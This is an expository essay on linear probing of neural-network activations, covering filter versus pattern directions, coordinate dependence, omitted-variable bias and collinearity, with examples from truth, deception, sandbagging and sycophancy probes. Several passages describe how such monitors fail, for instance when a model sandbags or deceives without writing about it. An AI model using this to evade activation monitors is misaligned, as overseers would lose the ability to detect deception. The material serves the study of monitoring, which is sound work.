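With the weights (1, 0), a harmful request that mentions no weapon scores only 1, and a little noise can push it below zero. The weights (1, −1) give every harmful request a score of 2. Dividing by their length, √2, for a fair comparison gives 1.41, which is still further from zero than 1. When the classes are perfectly separable, logistic regression without a penalty converges to the direction with the widest margin. With little noise, that direction is (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from a. The difference between the class means is (4, 0), which points exactly along a.

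The weights (1, −1) work because they are perpendicular to b. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) concludes from a similar example that the distractor largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights. In two dimensions, the distractor completely determines the direction of any readout that removes it altogether. If harm had moved the activations along (3, 1) instead of (2, 0), that readout would still have been (1, −1), up to its length. One therefore can't work out the feature from the weights alone. Garg and colleagues draw the same arrangement for the features "cat" and "happy". The two feature vectors are not perpendicular, but each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's vector, and both features can be recovered perfectly.

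Marks and Tegmark proposed mass-mean probing, which uses the mean difference as the probe. For new statements of the same kind as the training data, they multiply it by the inverse covariance, which gives the discriminant. For other kinds of statements they omit this correction, since one fitted to the interference in one dataset may be wrong for another. The plain mean difference generalised about as well as the other probes, and changing activations along it had more effect on the model's answers.

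Some later work still treats a classifier's weights as the feature. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes the vector perpendicular to the boundary between true and false statements as the "truth direction", and presents a support vector machine and the mass-mean probe as two ways to find it. By the argument above, the two methods will generally find different vectors, and the support vector machine's vector will depend on whatever else varied in the statements.

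### Concept vectors in image models

Researchers who study image classifiers use *concept activation vectors*, which are meant to point from the activations of images without some concept towards those of images with it. The usual method is to train a linear classifier on the two sets and take its weights. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared this with a vector based on the pattern:

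pattern vector = Cov(h, t) / Var(t)

where t is the concept label. For a label with two values, this is the mean difference.

To test which vector was closer to the concept's true direction, they used images in which they could control the concept. They stamped a time and date on 1 per cent of the melanoma images in a skin-cancer dataset, brightened a fifth of the images in one class of hand X-rays, and generated artificial birds whose parts they could swap. They then ran the same image through the network with and without the concept, and took the difference in activations as the true direction. The pattern vectors had a higher cosine with this direction in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, a standard image classifier, and on all three datasets. The filter vectors were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. Both results match those from the two-channel examples.

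Rescaling the activations before training brought the filters closer to the true direction, but the patterns were still closer. The patterns also needed no tuning, whereas the filters depended on the strength of the penalty. Pahde and colleagues also looked at which neurons contributed most to each vector for the stamped images. The neurons for the pattern responded to the stamp, but several of those for the filter responded to other things.

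The choice of direction matters when training a network not to rely on a concept. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) penalised image classifiers for depending on the background behind a bird. The penalty has to act along the direction in which the background changes the activations, and the mean difference worked better than the weights of the probes they tried.

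### What happens when the coordinates change

So far, the angle between a filter and a pattern has served as a measure of how badly the filter misleads. But the angle depends on the coordinates. Suppose one replaces every activation h by h' = Mh, where M is an invertible matrix. A step v in the old coordinates becomes Mv in the new ones, so a feature direction changes in the same way as the activations. Probe weights have to change differently if the probe is to give the same scores:

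w' = M⁻ᵀw, so that w'·h' = (M⁻ᵀw)·(Mh) = w·h

Here M⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of M. The transformation preserves every score and w·v, the amount by which the score rises after a step v, but not the cosine between w and v, because their lengths change.

In the two-channel example, the cosine between the weights (1, 2) and the pattern (1, 0) is 0.45. Recording channel 2 in units ten times smaller makes its numbers ten times larger and reduces its weight to 0.2. The pattern is still (1, 0), but the cosine is now 0.98. With units ten times larger than the original, the weights are (1, 20) and the cosine is 0.05. The classifier makes the same decisions in all three cases. Whitening changes the coordinates so that the noise is uncorrelated and equally large in every direction. In those coordinates, the discriminant and the mean difference are the same vector.

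Yao, Li and Liu (2026) prove in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that no rule can turn probe weights into directions consistently in every coordinate system unless it uses additional structure, such as an inner product, which defines lengths and angles. The pattern transform gets this structure from the covariance, which becomes MΣMᵀ in the new coordinates. Multiplying it by the transformed weights M⁻ᵀw gives MΣMᵀM⁻ᵀw = MΣw, so the pattern changes just as a direction should.

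Real models can be described in other coordinates. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, compare vectors called queries and keys by their dot products. Multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose does not change what a standard attention layer computes, but it can change the cosines between keys. Yao and colleagues criticise a memory-saving method that uses these cosines to choose which stored tokens to discard, because it could choose different tokens under two descriptions of the same model. Rotating the whole running total of activations does not cause this problem, because a rotation is its own inverse transpose and preserves every cosine.

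Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one particular network with one set of coordinates, whose angles are facts about that network. But they argue that one must show that the angles recur across training runs before drawing conclusions about anything beyond it.

The same rule explains some of the results on concept vectors. Concept vectors are commonly multiplied by the gradient of the network's output, using a dot product, to measure how sensitive the output is to the concept. Gradients transform like probe weights, so their dot product with a pattern is the same in all coordinates, while their dot product with a filter depends on the coordinates used. A probe trained with a penalty on its squared weights follows the rule only under rotations, because the penalty measures length in the current coordinates. Rescaling the activations therefore changes what the probe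 learns.

### The causal inner product

If angles require a choice of coordinates, one would like a principled way to choose. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, make a proposal for a language model's last layer. There the model holds a vector λ for the text so far and a vector γ for each word it could produce next (treating tokens as words), and the probability of word y after text x is proportional to

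exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

Replacing every γ by Aγ and every λ by A⁻ᵀλ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Training depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so it can't single out one inner product as correct.

A concept such as male versus female appears in both sets of vectors. The difference γ("queen") − γ("king") is a filter, and its dot product with λ gives the log-odds of "queen" against "king". The difference λ("She is the") − λ("He is the") is a pattern, because it is how the text's vector moves when the concept changes. Park and colleagues define a *causal inner product* as one that makes two concepts perpendicular whenever each can vary independently of the other. Gender and language are such a pair, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They prove that, given enough such concepts, this inner product converts each concept's filter into its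 pattern.

To find one, they assume that across words drawn evenly from the vocabulary, concepts that can vary freely are uncorrelated. This leads to

⟨γ, γ'⟩ = γᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ'

and to the pattern Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄ for a concept whose filter is γ̄. The derivation leaves one number per dimension undetermined. Park and colleagues set them all to one for convenience and say that they have no principle for choosing. Their conversion resembles that of Haufe and colleagues, who multiply a filter by the covariance of the activations. Both conversions behave correctly under a change of coordinates, but one uses the spread of words in the vocabulary and the other the spread of activations in a dataset, so they need not agree.

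Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model and found that, for 26 of them, the differences between word pairs pointed in a common direction. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the new inner product, apart from related ones such as different verb forms.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that this treatment would make almost anything nearly perpendicular. Using the inverse covariance effectively whitens the word vectors, spreading them out as evenly as possible, and random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are already nearly perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine between two random directions is about 0.016. Using the code from a follow-up paper on the same geometry, they found that words for joy were unrelated to the direction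 for sadness, although one would expect opposites to have negative cosines. Categories made of random words such as "toaster" and "penguin" were also perpendicular, as were categories in a model with random word vectors.

This is a strong objection to treating right angles as evidence of how a model organises concepts. It applies, for example, to *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which reports that 28 contrasts between pairs of languages were largely separable under this inner product in three models. Departures from a right angle are more informative, because whitening doesn't produce them by default. The objection also doesn't affect the argument that some inner product has to be chosen, or the finding that moving λ along the converted male–female direction made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but didn't change how likely "King" was relative to "king". A more basic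 limit is that the method covers only the last layer, whereas most probes read earlier ones. It also covers only concepts that pairs of single words can express.

### What the pattern still contains

The pattern transform assumes that activations are a linear function of the readout's score plus noise uncorrelated with that score. Activations can always be written that way, so the assumption never visibly fails. But the resulting pattern describes what varies with the score, which may not be the labelled property. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking how accurately a readout predicts before interpreting its pattern. If the score contains leftover noise, the pattern will include the channels where that noise occurs.

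The transform also doesn't separate a property from others that accompany it. Haufe and colleagues note that when two brain processes are correlated, the pattern for one also highlights the channels of the other, and that one can't tell from the data whether the brain links the two processes or the experimenter's choice of stimuli does. The pattern does at least exclude channels unrelated to either process, whereas a filter may include them.

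Marks and Tegmark saw something similar in LLaMA-2-13B, where the direction that separated true from false statements of the form "x is larger than y" was nearly opposite to the one for "x is smaller than y". They suggest this can happen when the model represents a second feature that correlates with truth in one set of statements and with falsehood in the other. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, a common direction separated true from false statements in both sets.

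A companion property can pull the mean difference away from the feature's direction. In the example of harmful requests, with ρ = 0.8, nine in ten harmful requests mention a weapon, so their average activation is 0.9 × (3, 1) + 0.1 × (1, −1) = (2.8, 0.8). The harmless ones average (−2.8, −0.8). The mean difference is (5.6, 1.6), which is 16 degrees away from a, towards the direction for weapons. The transform gives the same tilted direction, because the discriminant's pattern is the mean difference.

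## When the labels carry a second property

The tilt towards weapons follows a formula found in most textbooks on regression. Econometricians call it the omitted-variable formula. Statisticians know it as Cochran's formula, although Cochran credited it to Fisher, as *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) notes. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states it in terms of three regressions:

- long: y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + error
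- short: y = γx₁ + error
- auxiliary: x₂ = δx₁ + error

Substituting the auxiliary regression into the long one gives

γ = β₁ + δβ₂

So an analyst who leaves out x₂ gets the coefficient of x₁ plus a share of the coefficient of x₂, and the share depends on how closely x₂ follows x₁. If the price of flats is regressed on the number of rooms alone, for example, the coefficient for rooms includes some of the value of the floor area that comes with them. More data doesn't remove this error, because the regression without x₂ still estimates γ, only more precisely.

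### Two estimators with different biases

In the two-property model, h = a·t + b·g + noise, the activation is the outcome, and a researcher who labels only harm is running the short regression. The slope of g on t is ρ, so the coefficient on t is a + ρb. The mean difference compares t = +1 with t = −1 and is therefore twice as long:

Δ = 2(a + ρb)

The discriminant, Σ⁻¹Δ, has a different bias. Among harmful requests alone, g still varies, with variance 1 − ρ². If the rest of the noise has variance one in every direction, the covariance within each class is Σ = I + (1 − ρ²)bbᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Inverting it shows that the discriminant points along

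a + κb, where κ = (ρ − (1 − ρ²)a·b) / (1 + (1 − ρ²)‖b‖²)

For the mean difference, κ would be ρ. In the numerator, ρ comes from the correlation between the two properties, and the a·b term comes from noise cancelling and disappears when a and b are perpendicular. The denominator reduces the bias because activations within a class scatter along b whenever the harm and weapons labels differ, and the discriminant gives less weight to directions with a lot of scatter.

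Suppose a = (1, 0), b = (0, 3) and ρ = 0.8, so the second property moves the activations three times as far as the labelled one. The mean difference points along (1, 2.4) and has a cosine of 0.38 with a. The discriminant points along (1, 0.57), with a cosine of 0.87. At ρ = 1, both point along (1, 3), with a cosine of 0.32. No other method could do better on such data, because the two properties always change together and the data show only their combined effect, a + b.

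The discriminant looks much the safer of the two at ρ = 0.8. But its score rises by 2 when a request goes from harmless to harmful, and by 3.4 when it goes from not mentioning a weapon to mentioning one. The table shows what happens if one fits both readouts at ρ = 0.8 and then uses them on data with other correlations, assuming normally distributed noise:

| Readout | Cosine with a | Accuracy at ρ = 0.8 | At ρ = 0 | At ρ = −0.8 |
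|---|---|---|---|---|
| a itself | 1 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Discriminant | 0.87 | 92% | 63% | 34% |
| Mean difference | 0.38 | 90% | 50% | 11% |

On held-out data from the same source, both biased readouts beat the true direction. When the correlation reverses, both do worse than guessing.

The ranking of the two methods can also change. With a = (2, 0), b = (−1, 1) and ρ = 0.3, the mean difference is 10 degrees from a and the discriminant is 31 degrees from it, because noise cancelling now tilts the discriminant in the same direction as the correlation does. With b = (1, 1) and ρ = 0.8, the two effects nearly cancel, so the discriminant happens to point almost exactly along a. It's impossible to know which case applies without knowing b.

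### Format and wording

When each class of inputs comes from a different dataset, the label and the dataset are perfectly correlated. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested the language model Qwen3-14B on deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction means finding the best explanation), with 250 tasks of each kind. Each kind came from its own benchmark, as is usual in such studies. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe distinguished the three kinds with 100 per cent accuracy. They then used regression to remove the part of the activations that could be predicted from the benchmark's identity, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, close to the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing.

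The fall proves less than the paper's title claims. Benchmark and kind of reasoning correspond one to one, so removing what the benchmark predicts makes the three class averages equal. A linear probe's accuracy would then fall to chance even if the model had a distinct state for each kind of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the step may have removed genuine signal. When they kept only the two benchmarks with four answer options, the probe remained nearly perfect, so the number of options can't fully explain its accuracy. In their data ρ = 1, which is a good reason to distrust the original 100 per cent but doesn't show that the model reasons in only one way.

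Other studies removed the suspected cues from the text. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. In such tests the system prompt or the model's written reasoning often mentions the behaviour. Filtering out those tokens lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38. The study also trained models to show a behaviour without putting it into words. On these models the sandbagging probe scored 0.51, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered test, and the bias probe scored 0.58, compared with 0.74. Filtering may also remove some real signal, since a model may represent its behaviour most clearly while writing about it, but a monitor that works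 only when the model writes down what it is doing adds little to reading the text.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports a larger fall for probes that detect malicious requests. Their AUROC dropped from 1.0 to below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed. This is far below the chance level of 0.5, so the probes were still responding to some feature, but it was now associated with the opposite label. The probes depended on the removed words, but the models may still represent intent, because a probe can rely on an easy cue and leave a better one unused.

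One can also leave the text unchanged and measure how well its surface features predict the label. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B contradictory instructions, one in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, and one in the user's message. The 41 conflicts included whether to answer in JSON, a data format, or in plain prose. Probes read the activation at the last token before the reply and predicted which instruction the model would follow. A classifier given only the conflict, the wording of each instruction and which of the two was in the system prompt was right 80 per cent of the time. Among the probes, the discriminant reached 97 per cent, logistic regression 92 and the mean difference 81. All three would have looked impressive against a 50 per cent baseline, but the mean difference barely beat the surface-feature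 classifier.

The discriminant's 17-point margin over the baseline may still overstate its advantage. The baseline added separate terms for the conflict and the placement of the instructions, but had no term for their combination. If a model tends to follow an instruction to write prose wherever it is placed, then whether the model follows the system prompt depends on that combination.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated text-only baselines for several well-known probes and asked how much of the possible improvement each one achieved:

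share recovered = (probe's score − text-only score) / (best possible score − text-only score)

The best possible score for a published probe is usually unknown, so Garg sets it to 1. Probes that read a chatbot user's age, gender, education and social class from the model's activations had scored 94 to 98 per cent, but a classifier that saw only the conversation scored 92 to 98. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so they can't show whether the model forms a picture of its user. The evidence for maps was more mixed. The spelling of place names explained 61 per cent of the variance in location worldwide and 46 per cent within the United States, and the published probes recovered 63 to 77 per cent of what remained. Within New York City, spelling explained 33 per cent of the variance, while the probes explained 22 and 36 per cent in two sizes of model. In the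 Othello network, guessing that every stone still had its original colour was more accurate than the linear probe for black and white stones. The probe for "my" and "your" stones scored 99 per cent, far above its baseline of 81.

### Do truth and deception probes transfer?

A cue that gives away the label in one dataset often doesn't in another, so a probe that also works on data built differently is less likely to depend on such a cue. Some of Marks and Tegmark's truth probes do well by this standard. Garg found that short strings of words and characters predicted truth with 97 to 99 per cent accuracy in Marks and Tegmark's statements comparing two numbers, so a probe's success within those datasets is weak evidence that it detects truth. But a text classifier trained on the number statements got only 49 per cent on statements about Spanish–English translation, whereas the published probes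 got 97. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the probes got 96 to 99 per cent on negated translations, while the text classifier got 50.

Whether a probe transfers can depend on the layer it is trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of this kind. But on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0. Poulis and colleagues attribute this to a direction that separates true from false one way in affirmative sentences and the opposite way in negated ones. One property that behaves like this is whether the city is in the country named. It holds exactly when an affirmative sentence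 is true and exactly when a negated one is false, so ρ goes from 1 to −1. Probes from the middle layers onwards also worked on negated sentences, which suggests that the network has combined this property with the "not" by then. Researchers who study a single layer could therefore conclude that the model has a general truth direction or that it doesn't, depending on the layer.

What the user expects to hear can also coincide with truth, and Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They paired true and false statements with an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against the request. They also collected sycophantic lies, in which the model changed its answer to match the user's suggestion. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes for five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) transferred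 well to each other, but their AUROC on the two new datasets was about 0.55. A probe trained on the dishonesty instruction scored 0.28 on the five kinds, well below chance.

A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that a general truth direction exists and that probes trained on narrower data miss it. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a weighted sum could do equally well by combining several cues that each work in one dataset, even if the datasets share no common feature.

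They also found a good predictor of when a probe transfers. The ordinary cosine between two probes' weights explained 56 per cent of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets. A cosine that takes the covariance Σ of the test data into account explained 98 per cent:

cos_Σ(w, v) = wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw · vᵀΣv)

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so it doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Its success is partly built in, because the probe trained on the test dataset is almost always right there, and another probe whose scores closely follow it will usually be right too. Still, the comparison is a reason to be careful with conclusions drawn from ordinary cosines. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) describes most pairs of truth probes as near-orthogonal because their cosines were below 0.5. But random directions typically have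 a cosine of about 0.02, so a value of 0.4 would be a strong resemblance.

Deception probes have a less consistent record. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small model's lies about geography, and the probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But all the lies followed one template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, changed the situation as well as the topic. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B playing characters with a reason to lie. AUROC was 0.874 when the model had to say whether it had traded on inside information, 0.706 on its written reports about such trades, and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained directly on these three datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations contained usable information.

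The role-play data also contained a signal that transfers to other datasets. Yoo and Skapars split the activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the data vary along them. They used a search to pick the 8 to 15 components that transferred best, then fitted the weights on role-play alone. AUROC rose by about 0.22 on the trading reports and 0.23 on sandbagging. The search used labels from the target data, so these gains are an upper limit on what is possible without them. When a language model instead chose the components that it judged to be general, AUROC was 0.881 on the trading reports and 0.662 on sandbagging. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full probe.

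"Deception" may cover several things that need different probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of instructions used to make the training data explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in probe performance. Their best universal probe raised AUROC by 0.032, while matching a probe to each type of deception raised it by 0.108. They picked the matched probes after seeing the results, which biases the second figure upward, but tests on synthetic data suggested that the gain is achievable when the type is known in advance.

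### Adjusting for the second property

If the researcher has labels for both t and g, they can correct for this by regressing the activation on both (the long regression). The coefficient on t is then a.

*Partialling out* reaches the same coefficient through residuals: one regresses the activations on t − ρg, the part of t that g doesn't predict. *Linear Model and Extensions* calls this equivalence, the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, a sister result of Cochran's formula. Researchers more often subtract what g predicts from the activations and leave the labels alone. Regressing h on g has slope b + ρa, so what remains is

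h − (b + ρa)g = a(t − ρg) + noise

The mean difference of these residuals is 2(1 − ρ²)a. It points in the right direction, but at ρ = 0.8 it is only 36 per cent as long as it should be, so probing the residuals will make the property seem harder to read than it is. At ρ = 1 the mean difference is zero, as happened with the three kinds of reasoning.

The encoding probe of Shen and colleagues applies the long regression to many properties at once. It predicts each activation from all of them, then leaves out one group at a time and measures how much less of the variance it explains. In the upper layers of a speech model trained to recognise words, a decoding probe can still identify the speaker, but leaving out the speaker's identity hardly worsens the encoding probe's prediction. After training on speaker identification, leaving out identity removes nearly all of the predictive power in the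 top layers, while leaving out the speech sounds makes almost no difference, although a decoding probe can still recover them.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether syntax is decodable only because it correlates with particular words. They represented each word by its fastText vector and added syntactic labels such as part of speech. Removing the syntactic labels while keeping the word vectors worsened the prediction of activations in both BERT and the speech models. They conclude that syntax contributes separately from word identity. That would follow if the fastText vectors captured everything about word identity that affects the activations. Otherwise, the syntactic labels can pick up some of what the vectors miss.

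*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this problem with ice-cream sales and swimming-pool drownings, both of which rise on hot days. In simulated data for 120 days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but adjusting only for people's ratings of how hot it felt left it at 0.33. The ratings had a reliability of 0.4, meaning that 40 per cent of their variance came from the real temperature. Days with the same rating therefore still differed in temperature, and the hotter ones had more ice-cream sales and more drownings. In 92 per cent of 10,000 repetitions, the analysis wrongly found a link after adjusting for the ratings.

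Larger samples make this error more frequent because they make it easier to detect any association the poor control has left behind. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated a false-positive rate of 25 per cent, instead of the nominal 5, for 30,000 observations with correlations of only 0.2 and a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually regard as acceptable. Probing datasets can be even larger. The encoding probe for BERT used about 180,000 tokens, enough to detect a very small association left over from word identity.

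The same thing happens in the two-property model if a program labels mentions of weapons and makes random mistakes. Let r be the correlation between its labels and the true g. Adjusting for the program's labels gives the coefficient

a + [ρ(1 − r²) / (1 − ρ²r²)]·b

The second term disappears when the labels are perfect (r = 1), and the result is a + ρb, the same as without adjustment, when they are useless (r = 0). In the earlier case, where b is three times as long as a and ρ = 0.8, the unadjusted estimate is 67 degrees away from a. If the program is right on 95 per cent of inputs, r is 0.9 and the adjusted estimate is still 43 degrees away. At 99 per cent, it is 14 degrees away. Few researchers would worry about 95 per cent accuracy, and many now use language models to label their data.

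Adjustment also requires the researcher to have thought of the second property. Controlling for every variable one can think of is risky, since some controls create associations that weren't there.

### Removing the correlation from the data

All this is easier if ρ is zero from the start. The simplest way to achieve that is to select or weight inputs so that all four combinations of harm and weapons are equally common. The mean difference is then 2a, whatever the length of b. For the discriminant, however, balancing the data removes only the part of the bias that comes from ρ.

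Partly balancing the second property across the labels removes only part of the problem. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained sycophancy probes on replies to a professor who states a belief. A reply counts as sycophantic if it agrees with a false belief. To stop the probe from merely detecting agreement, they included replies that agreed with a true belief, but these were only 29 per cent of the non-sycophantic examples. A probe that detected only agreement would have an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. The best probe scored 0.976 on held-out examples, so it must have used something more. On arithmetic questions the best score was 0.879, hardly better than agreement alone would give if the mix was the same. Bajwa and Poesio say they did not check for this shortcut.

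Paired inputs also control for properties nobody has labelled. The researcher writes two versions of each input that differ only in the property of interest, runs the model on both, and subtracts one activation from the other. Everything the two versions share cancels, and the average difference is 2a. *The Illusion of Intent* recommends training on such pairs, using malicious and benign prompts that share vocabulary, and reports a substantial improvement in a small pilot study.

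It is hard to build pairs of prompts that differ in only one property. For their deception probe, Bajwa and Poesio took 306 true facts and cut each one off five words before the end. They ran the model on each fragment twice, once after a system prompt that called it an honest assistant and once after one that called it deceptive. The probe used only the activations on the fragment, where the text was identical. But those activations can carry information from the system prompt, so the pairs differ both in any intention to deceive and in whether the word "deceptive" has just appeared, and subtracting the activations can't separate the two. The best probe scored 0.992 on other data in which only the system prompt differed, but no probe scored above 0.706 on role-plays in which the answers themselves were honest or deceptive. Varying the instructions so that no particular word always accompanies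 deception would better test what the probe has learned.

Epidemiologists studying smoking can't make such pairs, because they can't randomly assign people to smoke for thirty years. They have to measure whatever else distinguishes smokers and adjust for it, and imperfect measurements make that adjustment less reliable. Someone studying a language model can toss a coin for each request to decide whether to add a weapon or leave it out, then run the model again. On average, random assignment removes the correlation with everything that was settled before the toss, whether or not anyone has measured it. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used much the same freedom when they put every instruction in both positions and combined five styles of system prompt with five styles of user message.

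Experimenters have that freedom over the inputs, but not over what the network does with them. Balp-Straffon and colleagues could decide where an instruction went, but their probes predicted which side the model chose, which no experimenter can assign at random. Prompts on which the model follows the developer will differ in other ways from prompts on which it follows the user. The same problem applies to probes for refusing, lying or sandbagging whenever the label records the model's own behaviour.

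## When several features carry the same information

Regressing the activations on both harm and mentions of weapons recovers a, the direction for harm, as long as some requests have one property without the other. But the estimate gets less precise as the correlation ρ between the properties approaches 1, because only those requests help to separate their effects. At ρ = 0.99, there are about five of them in a thousand. Statisticians call strong correlation among predictors collinearity, and it also affects probes, whose predictors are the correlated entries of an activation.

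### Variance inflation

The coefficient on t depends only on the part of t that g doesn't predict. That part has variance 1 − ρ², so each entry of the estimated a has variance

(σ²/n) · 1/(1 − ρ²)

where σ² is the noise variance in that entry and n is the number of requests. The factor 1/(1 − ρ²) is the variance inflation factor. It is 2.8 at ρ = 0.8, about 10 at ρ = 0.95 and about 50 at ρ = 0.99. At ρ = 0.99, one therefore needs 50 times as many requests to estimate a as precisely as with uncorrelated properties.

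The sum a + b stays easy to estimate because the two properties usually change together. But at ρ = 0.99, the variance of the estimated difference a − b is 199 times that of the estimated sum. If the estimate of a from a given sample is too large, the estimate of b will usually be too small.

Statisticians met this problem long before anyone trained probes. *Penalized Regression and Cross-Validation* describes how Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard, at the chemical company DuPont, predicted chemical properties from temperature, pressure and concentration. Because these measurements were correlated, small changes in the data caused large swings in the coefficients. In 1970 they proposed ridge regression, which reduces this instability by penalising large coefficients.

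A coefficient often changes sign because of collinearity, but it can also change sign because the models include different variables. In the house-price data of *Extending the Least Squares Algorithm*, the coefficient on bedrooms is negative in a model that includes living area and positive in one that leaves it out. Both coefficients could be correct, as in the earlier example of flats. Testing whether collinearity has made a coefficient unstable requires refitting the same model on new samples of houses.

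Collinear properties also make it hard to choose between readouts. Let a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.3 in each entry. The table gives the expected number of errors in predicting harm per 10,000 requests:

| Readout | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 0.99 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along a | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Along b | 1,003 | 254 | 54 | 4 |
| Along a + b | 500 | 125 | 25 | 0 |

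At ρ = 1, the readouts along a and b are equally accurate. The mixture is more accurate than either because it averages two noisy copies of the same signal. At ρ = 0.99, the readout along b would make about one error on a test set of 200 requests, which is hardly enough to distinguish it from the readout along a. Even a few mislabeled requests would hide the difference.

Two properties can also have similar directions without being correlated in the data. Garg and colleagues prove that linear probes can still recover all the features when their directions are very similar, but noise makes recovery harder. If a and b have length one and cosine c, the shortest probe that outputs 1 on a and 0 on b has length 1/√(1 − c²). Its squared length is the variance inflation factor with c in place of ρ. At c = 0.99, the probe is about seven times as long as one for a alone, and it amplifies noise by the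 same factor.

### More weights than examples

With more than two predictors, the inflation factor for one of them is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of its variance that the others explain. A probe on a typical language model has thousands of predictors, one for each entry of the activation, and often has fewer training examples than predictors. When it does, each entry is usually an exact weighted sum of the others on the training data, so R² = 1 and the factor is infinite.

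Suppose the activations have 4,096 entries and there are 1,000 training examples. The vectors v that are perpendicular to every training activation then fill at least 3,096 dimensions. Adding any of them to the probe's weights leaves every training score unchanged:

(w + v)·h = w·h

On a new input, v·h may not be zero, and the two probes may disagree. A probe with so many free weights can usually fit any labels perfectly, including random ones, so perfect training accuracy is not evidence of what the network represents.

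The discriminant Σ⁻¹Δ doesn't even exist in this case, because the estimated covariance has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore added a penalty λ:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

As λ grows, w turns towards the mean difference Δ. As λ shrinks to zero, w approaches the part of Δ perpendicular to all variation within the classes in the training data. Every training example of a class then gets the same score, so the separation looks perfect, but the scores of new examples will vary within each class.

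In all three of their models, for both truthfulness and sentiment, the best penalty was near τ, the average within-class variance per entry. That penalty gave an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Directions at the discriminant end of this range had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, so the penalty can change the direction a lot. τ was about 0.01 in a LLaMA model but 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model, so λ = 1 would be a heavy penalty in LLaMA and almost none in Gemma.

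### What ridge, lasso and maximum margin pick

When many weight vectors fit equally well, the training method determines which one results. Suppose two entries of the activation are exact copies of the label, x₁ = x₂ = t. Any weights on these entries that add up to 1 predict t perfectly.

Ridge regression penalises w₁² + w₂², which for a given sum of weights is smallest when they are equal. With a very small penalty, it gives (0.5, 0.5) on every sample. A ridge probe's weights can therefore be stable across samples even though (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit the data equally well.

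The lasso instead penalises |w₁| + |w₂|, which equals 1 for every split between non-negative weights, so a tiny difference between the entries determines which split it chooses. If x₂ is 1 per cent larger than x₁, the lasso puts all the weight on x₂, because a slightly smaller weight on it gives the same prediction. If x₁ is 1 per cent larger, the lasso puts all the weight on x₁. The ridge weights stay close to (0.5, 0.5) in both cases.

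When the classes are separable, support vector machines and unpenalised logistic regression give the maximum-margin direction, which here is also (0.5, 0.5), up to its length. This direction generally differs from the ridge solution because it depends only on the examples nearest the boundary, while ridge regression with squared error uses every example. Moving or removing a few borderline examples can therefore change the direction of a maximum-margin probe, even in a dataset of thousands.

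A probe's initial weights can also affect the direction it finds. Plain gradient descent changes the weights only by adding multiples of training activations, so any component of the initial weights perpendicular to all of those activations stays unchanged unless a penalty shrinks it. This component is zero if the weights start at zero, but with random initialization it differs between seeds. It has no effect on training scores, so they can't be used to detect it.

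### Neurons chosen by a sparse probe

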